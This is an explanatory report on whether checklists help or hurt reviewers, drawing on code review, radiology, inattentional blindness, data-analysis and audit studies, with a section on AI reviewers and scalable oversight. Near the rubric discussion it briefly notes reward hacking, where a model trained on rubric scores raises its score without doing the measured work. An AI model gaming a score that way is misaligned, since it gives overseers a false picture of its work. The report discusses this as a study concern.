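# Checklist-directed and open-ended review in human and AI oversight

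## What are directed and open-ended review, and how are they compared?

In directed review, someone tells the reviewer which flaws, or kinds of flaw, to look for in a piece of work, usually by providing a list. In open-ended review, the reviewer has no list and looks for anything wrong. Auditors, radiologists and programmers do both, as do the AI systems that now check other AI systems' work. Researchers compare the two to learn whether a list helps reviewers find the flaws on it, and whether it also makes them more likely to miss flaws that aren't on it.

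Suppose a programmer at an accounting software company must decide whether a change written by an AI coding agent can go live. The change is about 200 lines of code that let customers download all their invoices in one file, and it has four bugs. One line writes the customer's email address to a log file. A database query fetches invoices without checking which company the user belongs to. The code rounds each amount before adding tax, so some totals are off by a cent. The loop that collects the invoices stops one page early, so the file is missing the last few.

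Suppose the programmer has a list of five bug types: personal data in logs, database queries that reach beyond the customer's own records, new web routes without an integration test, outdated encryption, and renamed fields that other programs rely on. (The first three are close to the "Always check" items in a sample instruction file from the documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, a product in which several AI agents examine a code change.) The email address and the unchecked query are listed flaws, and the rounding error and the missing page are unlisted flaws. With the list, the programmer reports both listed flaws but misses both unlisted ones. The programmer also raises a false alarm, a reported flaw that is not there, by objecting to a log line that contains only a harmless invoice number. Without the list, the same programmer might have caught the query and the rounding error.

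The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that a reviewer reports. Here it is 50 percent in both reviews, two bugs out of four, so the overall rate does not show how they differ. With the list, the rate is 100 percent for listed flaws and zero for unlisted ones, while without the list it is 50 percent for each kind.

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many bugs a change contains or can calculate a detection rate, so experimenters plant their own bugs, called seeded flaws.

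The reviewer may also be an AI model. A critic is a model asked to find faults in a piece of work, with or without a checklist. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, often an AI model, uses to score a piece of work. A rubric-free judge gives an overall verdict without one.

A checklist may help reviewers by reminding them what to check. Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, treats every checklist as a memory aid and remarks that even professional evaluators often forget things they ought to check. But a checklist may also hurt by causing inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. For example, a programmer looking for email addresses in log lines may miss a loop that ends too soon.

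### Four kinds of checklist

Scriven defines a checklist broadly, as a list of factors, criteria, tasks or similar items to consider separately in order to perform a task. This covers both a laundry list and a pilot's preflight list. People arguing about whether "checklists work" often confuse at least four things.

A narrow task, such as "look for security problems", names an area to search but no particular flaws. The programmer who gets this instruction still has to work out what a security problem would look like in an invoice export. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave one group of developers roughly this kind of instruction, telling them that the researchers were interested in security issues and defining a software vulnerability.

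A list of named flaws gives reviewers more specific direction than a security instruction alone. Another group in the same experiment got the security instruction and 22 questions to answer with yes, no or irrelevant. The researchers had cut these down from a 78-item checklist by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security.

Some checklists come with a reading procedure that tells the reviewer where to look and in what order. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) built a plain and a guided checklist from the same 18 items. Developers with the plain version saw the list in a side panel and used it as they liked. For developers with the guided version, software went through the code one block at a time, highlighted the block under review, showed only the items that applied to it, and did not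 move on until the developer had ticked them. Because the items were identical, a difference between the groups should come from the procedure. But developers with the plain list could dismiss a warning and leave items unticked, so a difference may also come from the guided group using more of the list.

Finally, there are lists of steps to carry out, as in aviation and surgery. *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* traces their spread to a 1935 accident in which two expert pilots died because nobody had released the gust lock, a device that holds an aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground. Boeing then wrote checklists so that crews would not skip such tasks. The surgical checklist in WHO (2009), the World Health Organization's manual for hospitals, similarly has a nurse confirm aloud, for example, that the team has finished counting instruments,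 sponges and needles. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* distinguishes two ways of using such lists. In "Read-Do", people consult the list as they work, and in "Do-Confirm", they go through it afterwards to check that the work is complete.

A list of steps keeps people from forgetting known actions, while a list of flaws is meant to help them find a fault when nobody knows where it is or whether it exists. Evidence that a surgical checklist reduces complications therefore doesn't by itself show that a list of bug types improves a search for bugs. The distinction is sometimes blurred. The WHO checklist, for example, also includes open-ended prompts for the nurse to raise any equipment problems and for the team to discuss its key concerns for the patient's recovery.

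### What a fair test has to measure

In a fair test, comparable reviewers examine the same material, some with the checklist and some without. Researchers plant some flaws that the checklist covers and some that it doesn't. The same people shouldn't review the same code first without the checklist and then with it, because they might find more bugs the second time even without it.

Such a test must fill in each row of the table below. The figures are invented, for a code change with 20 flaws, four of which are on the checklist.

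| Outcome | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws found | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Unlisted flaws found | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| All flaws found | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 3 |
| Minutes spent | 60 | 40 |

This list does harm, at least if all flaws matter equally, because a reviewer who uses it misses three more flaws than one who doesn't. Suppose researchers seed otherwise clean code with only the four listed flaws. If reviewers behave as before, the researchers will find that the list raises detection from 50 to 75 percent, halves false alarms and saves a third of the time, and they will recommend it. Their measurements are correct, but they can't show the harm because the code contains no unlisted flaws for reviewers to miss.

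The total alone would also mislead, because it depends on how many listed and unlisted flaws the experimenter plants. If the list had named 16 of the 20 flaws, reviewers with the same detection rates would have found 13 flaws with the list and 10 without it.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues measure both effectiveness, the share of defects a reviewer finds, and efficiency, the number found per unit of time. In the invented table, the reviewer finds 10.5 flaws an hour with the list and 10 without it, so the harmful list is slightly more efficient. Part of the loss in effectiveness might come from the reviewer stopping early, once every item is ticked, and a study that holds time fixed would remove that part.

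Real studies often leave the unlisted row empty because they include no known defects outside the checklist. Braz and colleagues chose their two seeded vulnerabilities partly because the checklist covers them, then revised the code to remove other problems. This suits their question of whether a checklist helps developers find vulnerabilities, and it makes the scoring cleaner, but it can't show whether the checklist leads developers to miss problems it doesn't list. In the experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, every defect also matches at least one checklist item. They asked developers with the checklist to note any other defects they found, but sorted remarks into hits on known defects and false positives. A real problem outside the researchers' catalog would therefore apparently have been counted as a false positive.

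OpenAI's tests of its own AI reviewer come closer to covering the full table. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how the company tested rules that teams write for Codex, its coding agent. "Coverage" measures whether the reviewer finds violations of the rules, "restraint" whether it leaves clean code alone, and "retention" whether it still catches ordinary bugs outside the rules. These correspond to the table's rows for listed flaws, false alarms and unlisted flaws. The post gives a figure only for coverage, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the rules make the reviewer miss more ordinary bugs.

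### List against no list, short list against long list

People who warn that checklists backfire may mean that a reviewer with a list does worse than one without, or that a reviewer with a long list does worse than one with a short list. Anthropic makes the second kind of claim in its documentation, which warns that a long instruction file "dilutes the rules that matter most." If that is right, a team with forty rules might do well to cut some, but it doesn't follow that the team would do better with no rules, or that five rules are better than none.

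*Less is More* separates these questions by using four groups. Braz and colleagues gave one group no special instruction, one the security instruction alone, one the 22-item list, and one a seven-item list. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of a narrow task. Comparing the security instruction with the 22-item list isolates what the list adds. Without the instruction-only group, a reader might credit the list with an effect that came from the word "security." Comparing the two lists tests the effect of length, but the researchers shortened the list by dropping items irrelevant to the code, so relevance changed along with length.

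Shortening a list also changes which flaws count as listed. If a team cuts its list from 22 items to seven, some flaws are on both lists, some only on the long one, and some on neither. The shorter list could raise detection of the seven types it keeps and lower detection of the fifteen it drops. A study that seeds only flaws of the seven kept types would not measure the drop in detection of the others.

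### Scalable oversight and its lists

Much of the current interest in these questions comes from scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check unaided, often with the help of other AI models. Definitions differ in emphasis. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, who describe the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively when training AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. A programmer can face both problems when an AI makes too many changes to read in a day and some are in code that only the AI seems to understand. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same two reasons, speed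 and expertise, why human supervision scales badly.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim while a person judges the arguments. Other methods break a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise, or check the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In Constitutional AI, a model gives feedback based on written principles, which can partly substitute for continuous human judgment, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

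*Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though this seems to refer to formal schemes such as debate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an AI reviewer examines every code change inside OpenAI. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz presents this as scalable oversight in practice. The aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

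Human and AI reviewers in this setting often work from lists, rubrics or written policies, partly because a list can supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. Srikanth gives the example of a notification inside Codex whose name ends in "completed." It is labeled "experimental", and an AI agent tidying the code might reasonably change the ending to "done." The program would still compile, but another OpenAI service that listens for the old name would stop receiving the notification. A newcomer probably couldn't tell this from the change itself. Supplying that fact in a written rule is different from reminding an expert to look for something they already understand.

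Explicit criteria also make judgments easier to divide up and repeat. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. In this report, a judge with a purely holistic rubric counts as a rubric-free judge. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a code change is "good" may still agree on whether it writes email addresses to a log.

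False alarms also reduce the value of a review. Trębacz and colleagues value a reported bug as the chance that it is real times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug saves 30 minutes, checking a report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through lost trust and distraction. A report with a 60 percent chance of being right is then worth 18 − 10 − 4 = 4 minutes. At 40 percent it is worth 12 − 10 − 6 = −4 minutes, so the reviewer should not report it. A team can set that threshold in written guidelines. Anthropic's sample file also has a "Do not report" list, which covers generated files and anything that automated checks already enforce. However, detection rates don't distinguish a reviewer that notices a flaw and withholds it as instructed from one that never noticed it.

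Scriven argues that when a list of criteria is used for scoring, it must be complete or nearly complete, since otherwise something poor on a missing criterion can still score well. An invoice export that drops its last page would get full marks on the five-item list if it avoided the five named bugs. Gaps matter more when developers use rubric scores to train a model, because they allow reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

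## Does searching for one thing make experts miss another?

Searching for one thing can make experts miss another. Radiologists marking small spots on a lung scan often miss a large tumor elsewhere on the same scan, and experience doesn't seem to protect them. But most of the evidence concerns narrow tasks, in which people look for or count one kind of thing. Few experiments compare a reviewer who has a list with one who searches freely. The best-known radiology result doesn't make that comparison, though it is easy to think it does.

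### Inattentional blindness and attentional set

In *Gorillas in our midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris showed viewers, almost all of them undergraduates, a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Each viewer counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players and stayed in view for five seconds. Afterwards the researchers asked viewers increasingly direct questions, from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen the gorilla or the woman with the umbrella. Of 192 viewers, 46 percent had missed the unexpected figure. The counting seems to be responsible, because in a similar 1970s experiment that Simons and Chabris review, people who watched without a task always noticed the umbrella woman.

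Making the counting task harder made viewers more likely to miss the intruder. It was noticed by 64 percent of those who kept a single count and 45 percent of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes. Most of that gap came from videos that showed the teams as superimposed, semi-transparent figures. In the ordinary videos the rates were 71 and 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

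Color also affected whether people noticed the unexpected figure. The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of the people who watched the black team saw it, compared with 27 percent of those who watched the white team. The umbrella woman wore pale colors that matched neither team, and people noticed her at similar rates whichever team they watched.

Psychologists explain this by an attentional set, the features that a task makes a viewer ready to notice. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) summarizes experiments in which Most and colleagues tested this idea with simple shapes. People counted how often black shapes bounced off the edges of a screen while ignoring white ones. They noticed an extra shape drifting across the screen more often when it was dark gray than when it was light gray. People who counted the white shapes' bounces noticed the light gray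 shape more often. About 30 percent of viewers missed a red cross, even though it stood out from the black and white shapes.

People searching for one thing are therefore more likely to notice other things that resemble it than things that don't. If the same holds for code, a programmer looking for email addresses may miss the faulty loop but still notice a phone number in a log line.

In two surgical experiments, image guidance made participants more precise but less likely to notice unexpected problems. In one that Hults and colleagues describe, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Some had an ordinary display, while others saw the outlines of arteries and optic nerves drawn over the image. Without telling the participants, the researchers had left a screw in the cadaver and draped an optic nerve into the sinus. Those with the outlines steered more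 accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 with the ordinary display. In the other experiment, on medical students and junior doctors, nine of ten without guidance noticed a stray surgical clip. In each of four groups with some form of image guidance, between two and four of ten noticed it, although all four groups worked faster and more precisely.

These groups were small, and in a third experiment, surgeons who only watched a video of an operation noticed foreign objects about equally often with and without an overlay. Having to count instrument movements did make a difference. Of the surgeons who counted, 3 of 39 noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of 34 who didn't count. The researchers think that overlays did harm in the earlier work because using them took effort. If so, the effort of applying a checklist matters as much as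 its contents.

### Radiologists who search for lung nodules

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 radiologists a familiar task: finding lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer, in a series of CT scans. They had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists didn't see it, and eye tracking showed that most of those had looked straight at its location.

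A radiologist who filters out a gorilla in a lung scan is arguably doing nothing wrong, because it has no medical relevance. An attentional set can cover meaning as well as color, so radiologists might do better with a real disease. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The invisible breast cancer* with 50 radiologists, about half of them trainees. Each examined seven chest scans, the first for practice, and was told to click on every nodule of 3 millimeters or more. The researchers did not mention other abnormalities. The last scan, from a real patient, contained 11 nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across, which was visible in 17 of the scan's 66 slices. The researchers chose this scan because they thought anyone looking for the mass would find it easily.

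Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists missed the mass and 15 missed the swollen lymph nodes. The number who missed the mass may be even higher, because Williams and colleagues counted radiologists as having noticed it if they said yes when asked whether the scan showed signs of breast cancer. Three of the 17 who said yes had answered no to at least one of two broader questions: whether the scan seemed different from the others and whether they had noticed any other medically relevant finding. A few may have said yes only because the question mentioned breast cancer.

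Radiologists missed tumors less often than gorillas, so relevance may help somewhat. Hults and colleagues also point out that the mass was outside the chest wall, while the radiologists were looking for nodules inside it. Some of the misses may therefore have occurred because the task affected where the radiologists looked, as well as what they were ready to notice.

The radiologists who saw the mass and those who missed it had similar years of experience and found similar shares of the nodules. Chest specialists did no better than other radiologists. The evidence was too weak to show whether the number of chest scans a radiologist reads each week made a difference.

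In other fields, the evidence is mixed on whether expertise reduces inattentional blindness. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found it in 62 percent of novices and 56 percent of experts, a difference that could be due to chance. Hults and colleagues found that experienced police officers were better than trainees at noticing a gun on a dashboard during a simulated traffic stop. However, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) reports that fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print. Robson and Tangen regard this as a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out what is irrelevant to a match. Choosing more experienced reviewers is therefore at best an unreliable way to prevent such misses.

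### What the follow-up study compared

Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists. Only one missed the breast mass and three missed the lymph nodes. These radiologists had a checklist. Beside each scan was the question of which abnormalities were present, with boxes to tick for lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings. Their review was therefore not open-ended, although the paper describes them as searching for "a broader range of abnormalities".

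| | Main study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50 | 30 others |
| Trainees among them | 26 | 10 |
| Task | Click on every nodule of 3 mm or more | Tick which of five named abnormalities are present |
| Breast mass named in the task | No | Yes |
| Scans | 7 | 2 |
| Setting | Supplied laptop, with eye tracking | Online, on the radiologist's own device |
| Missed the breast mass | 33 (66%) | 1 (3%) |
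| Missed the swollen lymph nodes | 15 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

Both groups did directed review. The mass was an unlisted flaw in the main study and a listed flaw in the follow-up, and the share of radiologists who missed it fell from 66 to 3 percent, which shows how much naming a flaw can help reviewers find it. Hults and colleagues leave the follow-up out of their review because its participants knew to look for a breast mass. Nobody asked a third group just to report whatever was wrong. Such a group might have missed the mass about as rarely as the follow-up group, or far more often.

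Even the effect of naming is hard to measure exactly here, because the follow-up differed from the main study in other ways. It used different people in a different setting, with fewer scans to tire them. Its participants also only had to say whether nodules were present, while those in the main study had to find and click on each one. Simons and Chabris's results suggest that this much lighter task alone would have helped. Still, none of these differences seems likely to account for most of such a large drop.

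Hults and colleagues mention another study that compares searching for a named target with ordinary reading. It used brain scans of 60 patients known to have a particular kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients, a detection rate of 65 percent. Two radiologists told to look for that lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, or 93 percent. This is good evidence that naming a flaw helps reviewers find it, even compared with open-ended review by specialists. The summary gives no figure for what the two radiologists overlooked while searching for the lesion.

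One experiment, also led by Williams, suggests that looking for one thing need not make experts miss another. The researchers showed radiologists abdominal scans containing two liver and two kidney abnormalities, and told 18 of them that the patients were liver donors and 19 that they were kidney donors. On average the radiologists found 44 percent of the abnormalities, with no significant difference between the named organ and the other one, although they searched the named organ more thoroughly. Unlike the radiologists in the nodule study, they were told to report any region that concerned them, which may have kept their search broad. The study may also have been too small to detect a difference, or the first abnormality outside the expected organ may have made the radiologists more alert.

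Hults and colleagues would hesitate to call misses in such a study inattentional blindness, a term they reserve for missing things that people have no reason to expect. Someone who knows that other problems may turn up will set aside some attention for them, and is then dividing attention between tasks. Tests of attention and memory help predict who does well when attention is divided, but they barely predict who notices something wholly unexpected. An organization could therefore use these tests to select reviewers who are good at watching for several known kinds of flaw, but probably not reviewers who are good at noticing flaws nobody thought of.

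### Satisfaction of search

Finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist more likely to miss the next, even when the job is to find them all. This effect is called satisfaction of search. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review more than fifty years of work on it and cite an estimate that it accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

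The name comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied after the first find and stop looking. That seems to explain only some of the misses. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In another study, radiologists had looked at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed. Adamo and colleagues discuss two other explanations. Finding one target may prepare people to see similar ones and make them worse at seeing different ones, much like an attentional set. Or the first target may keep using up attention and working memory. People miss fewer second targets if the experimenter removes the first from the display after they find it, which supports the second explanation.

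A checklist seems like an obvious remedy, since it would prompt the radiologist to move on to the next item after finding something. In the University of Utah's *Missing the radiological forest for the trees*, Williams suggests that checklists of commonly missed findings might also help with narrow searches, as might a general look at the scan before any specific search.

Berbaum and colleagues tested the idea over many years by having each radiologist read the same chest X-ray twice, once as it was and once with a simulated nodule added. If the radiologist was worse at detecting the original abnormality when the nodule was present, the nodule must have been responsible. In Berbaum, Franken and colleagues' *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, 20 readers described aloud what they were attending to as they searched. Unexpectedly, the effect disappeared. The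 researchers wondered whether talking had led the readers to make up informal checklists.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues then gave an actual checklist to 20 radiologists reading 57 chest X-rays, about half of them with abnormalities (*Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, 2006). Again they found no satisfaction-of-search effect, but the radiologists were less accurate overall than readers who had talked their way through the same images. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.68, against 0.75 for the readers who talked. This measure is roughly the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers concluded that they could not recommend the checklist, and suggested that it clashed with each reader's own way of searching. Eighteen of the 20 radiologists found it tedious and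 time-consuming, according to *A checklist*, a report on the study by the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

But neither group read in silence without a checklist, as radiologists normally do, so the study can't show whether the checklist lowered accuracy or talking raised it. Readers using the checklist also had to turn away from the image, which could have lowered their accuracy whatever the checklist contained.

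To remove that problem, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists go through a checklist aloud while reading 64 X-rays (*The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, 2016). This time, adding a nodule did produce the effect, making the radiologists much more reluctant to report other abnormalities, as it had in the team's latest study of the effect. Adamo and colleagues note that this kind of reluctance reduces false alarms along with correct reports, so the nodule seems to have made readers want more evidence before reporting an abnormality. A checklist that only directs them where to look next wouldn't change how much evidence they want.

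The lists differed in kind, so these results need not conflict with the near-perfect detection in Williams's follow-up. The 2006 checklist began with an overall impression and then the lungs, in an order based on how radiologists usually search. Radiologists reading a chest X-ray would have looked at the lungs anyway, but the follow-up named a specific abnormality, a breast mass, that someone counting nodules may not have had in mind.

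Structured report templates have a similar aim, with a heading for each thing the radiologist should comment on. Daniel Powell, a resident in New York, led a team that turned a standard template for CT scans of the face and jaw into a checklist, hoping that residents would miss less. The team compared missed findings in the year before the checklist was introduced with those in the six months after, in two training programs. The checklist did not reduce missed findings in either program, according to AuntMinnie's *Checklist structured reporting macros don't benefit radiology residents*. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, since the residents and the patients change over time. The result is still plausible, because a resident can fill in "normal" under a heading without looking at the image again.

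### A laboratory version of incidental findings

An incidental finding is a significant abnormality that wasn't the target of a radiologist's search, such as a broken rib noticed while checking for pneumonia. Radiologists are expected to report these findings too. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, studied how they get missed by giving ordinary volunteers a simplified search task, which allowed more trials than working radiologists have time for. Each volunteer memorizes some specific pictures, such as a particular mug, and some broad categories, such as "animals", then searches displays of objects for any of them. The specific pictures stand in for the suspected disease, and the categories for everything else a radiologist should report.

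When members of the categories were rare, appearing on 10 percent of trials, volunteers missed 37 percent of them but only 4 percent of the specific pictures. When the two kinds of target were equally common, the miss rates were closer, at 23 percent for the categories and 9 percent for the specific pictures. Targets seem easier to miss when they are rare or vaguely defined, and real flaws outside a reviewer's main concern tend to be both. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* also reports more misses for targets defined by category. It found no drop in accuracy for a second target after a first, so satisfaction of search can't explain those misses.

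Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tried three ways to reduce the misses, beginning with reminders. Twelve volunteers memorized three pictures and three categories, such as animals. In one block of the experiment, about every tenth trial put a red box around a single object and asked whether it was a target. Volunteers almost always answered correctly, so they could recognize an animal when asked about one. Yet they still missed animals in the ordinary displays as often as before. The reminders also failed when the memorized set was cut to one picture and one category.

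Next, the researchers had volunteers give two answers for each display, one for the specific pictures and one for the categories. This did not help much either. The third method was a checklist on which volunteers had to confirm, for every display, whether each target was present or absent. With the checklist, they missed far fewer category members but took much longer.

To benefit from a checklist, a reviewer seems to need to work through its items. Having them in mind or seeing an occasional reminder had no measurable effect. The guided code-review checklist from the previous section requires developers to work through the items, because its software won't move on until they have ticked each one. This could add a lot of time, however. The volunteers had a handful of targets and displays of at most 12 objects, while a code reviewer may have 22 questions and hundreds of lines. Because the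 volunteers had memorized every target, the experiments measure how to find listed flaws that are broadly described. They don't measure how a checklist affects the detection of flaws that nobody listed.

### A gorilla in the data

An experiment on data analysis comes closer to comparing directed with open-ended review. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. Some students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in average steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The others only had to say what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found it (64 percent), compared with five of the 19 with hypotheses (26 percent).

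The difference is large, and it appeared even though the students with hypotheses also had an open question at the end. The odds of finding the gorilla were about five times higher without hypotheses. But there were only 33 students, and by a standard calculation the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to odds more than 20 times higher.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, dispute Yanai and Lercher's broader conclusion that scientists should sometimes explore data without a hypothesis. They argue that nobody can, because what people look for and regard as worth noticing always depends on ideas they already have. They may be right about science in general, but this doesn't explain away the result. The students with the open question surely had ideas of their own, and they still did better than those who received three ideas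 from someone else.

A more serious problem is that the experiment may not involve inattentional blindness. A student can compare two averages or calculate a correlation without drawing a plot, and a student who never drew one never had the gorilla in view. The hypotheses may have changed which analyses the students ran, or used up the effort they were willing to spend, without making them overlook anything on the screen. If so, telling every student to plot the data first might close much of the gap between those with hypotheses and those without.

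## Do fraud checklists help auditors find fraud?

Fraud checklists don't reliably help auditors find fraud, and in some experiments they did harm. In two studies, auditors who filled in a checklist on a fraud case judged fraud less likely than auditors without one did. Other studies found no effect or an improvement. Most of this research measures how risky auditors think a company is, or which tests they plan to run, which is only indirect evidence of whether they would have found the fraud.

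A checklist might do harm partly because an incomplete list can look complete. The best-known evidence for this comes from a study of why cars won't start.

### How an incomplete list can look complete

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes, and those into more specific causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents, for example at nuclear plants, and they underestimate the risk if they leave out a branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama. Its five emergency cooling systems were supposed to be independent, but their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

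The same three researchers had published an experiment on such omissions in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six main branches, each listing specific causes, such as lights left on under the battery branch, and a seventh heading, "All Other Problems". In the instructions, the researchers warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each heading. Two other groups saw versions with three of the six branches removed.

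| Share of failures attributed to | Full diagram (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
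| "Other" if students had allowed for the missing branches | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students with the full diagram attributed 39 percent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those branches were missing, that 39 percent should have moved to "other", but only about a sixth of it did. In the other group, a little over a quarter of the missing share moved. Students attributed the rest to the branches they could still see. They partly noticed the gaps, since their estimates for "other" doubled in the first group and tripled in the second, but the estimates should have risen sixfold in the first and eightfold in the second.

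The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience. Thirteen who saw the full diagram put "other" at 6 percent. Sixteen who saw a version without the starting system, ignition and mischief put "other" at 21.5 percent, but the right figure was 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40 percent of the omitted causes' share to "other", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same diagram. The comparison is rough because there were so few mechanics.

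Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, people's tendency to judge something as common if examples come to mind easily. The diagram brings some causes to mind but not others. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation and two others. One is ambiguity about what each heading covers. A student who thinks of a faulty starter might file it under "battery" if no other heading fits better. The other is credibility. Students may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes, which would be sensible for most diagrams. An auditor might assume the same about a checklist from head office.

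Fox and Clemen (2005) posed a more serious challenge in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, arguing that people start by giving every heading an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. Each heading starts at about 14 percent when there are seven and 25 percent when there are four. If this is right, people can underestimate "other" without having forgotten anything. Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies, even among leading experts in decision analysis, although it shrank as people knew more about the subject. They conclude that availability and ambiguity can't fully account for it.

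But equal shares can't fully account for the car experiment either. A student who started "other" at 25 percent and then moved too little toward 47 or 61 percent would end up above 25, but both groups ended up below 25, at 14 and 22.7 percent. Some students probably forgot the missing causes, or trusted the diagram to include them.

The experiment compared a long list with a short one. Nobody estimated the causes without a diagram, so it can't show that a short list is worse than no list. The students also weren't searching for anything. Still, it suggests that reviewers with an incomplete list will underestimate how much is left to find, and so may stop too early. Ending the list with "anything else?" may not prevent this, because the students underestimated despite having both such a heading and an explicit warning.

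### Red-flag questionnaires

Auditors assess the risk of fraud while planning an audit, and the assessment affects which tests they run. Many audit firms give them a questionnaire about red flags, which are conditions that often accompany fraud, such as a single family controlling management.

Pincus tested such a questionnaire in 1989 by comparing auditors who used it with auditors who did not. Wood reports in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect when assessing fraud* that the questionnaire made no significant difference on a case without fraud, but that auditors who used it gave lower risk ratings on a case with fraud. The questionnaire therefore seems to have made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart. If it had lowered ratings equally on both cases, it might only have made auditors less suspicious in general, which would at least have reduced false alarms.

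Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that had led to enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors rated the risk of fraud and then planned audit tests. The researchers varied whether auditors had a standard risk checklist, organized by the categories in the American fraud standard of the time, and whether they had a standard audit program, a ready-made set of tests, or had to design their tests from scratch. They scored each plan against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and also measured how inclined the auditors were to consult fraud specialists.

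Auditors with the risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard program designed less effective tests, and they were no more willing to call in a specialist, who might have made up for the weaker tests. Both tools therefore did harm, although only the risk checklist is a list of things to look for. The standard program is a list of steps, and a fraudster who knows the steps can plan around them.

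It is less clear how much harm a low risk rating does. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective tests, but they were more eager to consult fraud specialists. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore do harm mainly by making auditors less likely to consult them.

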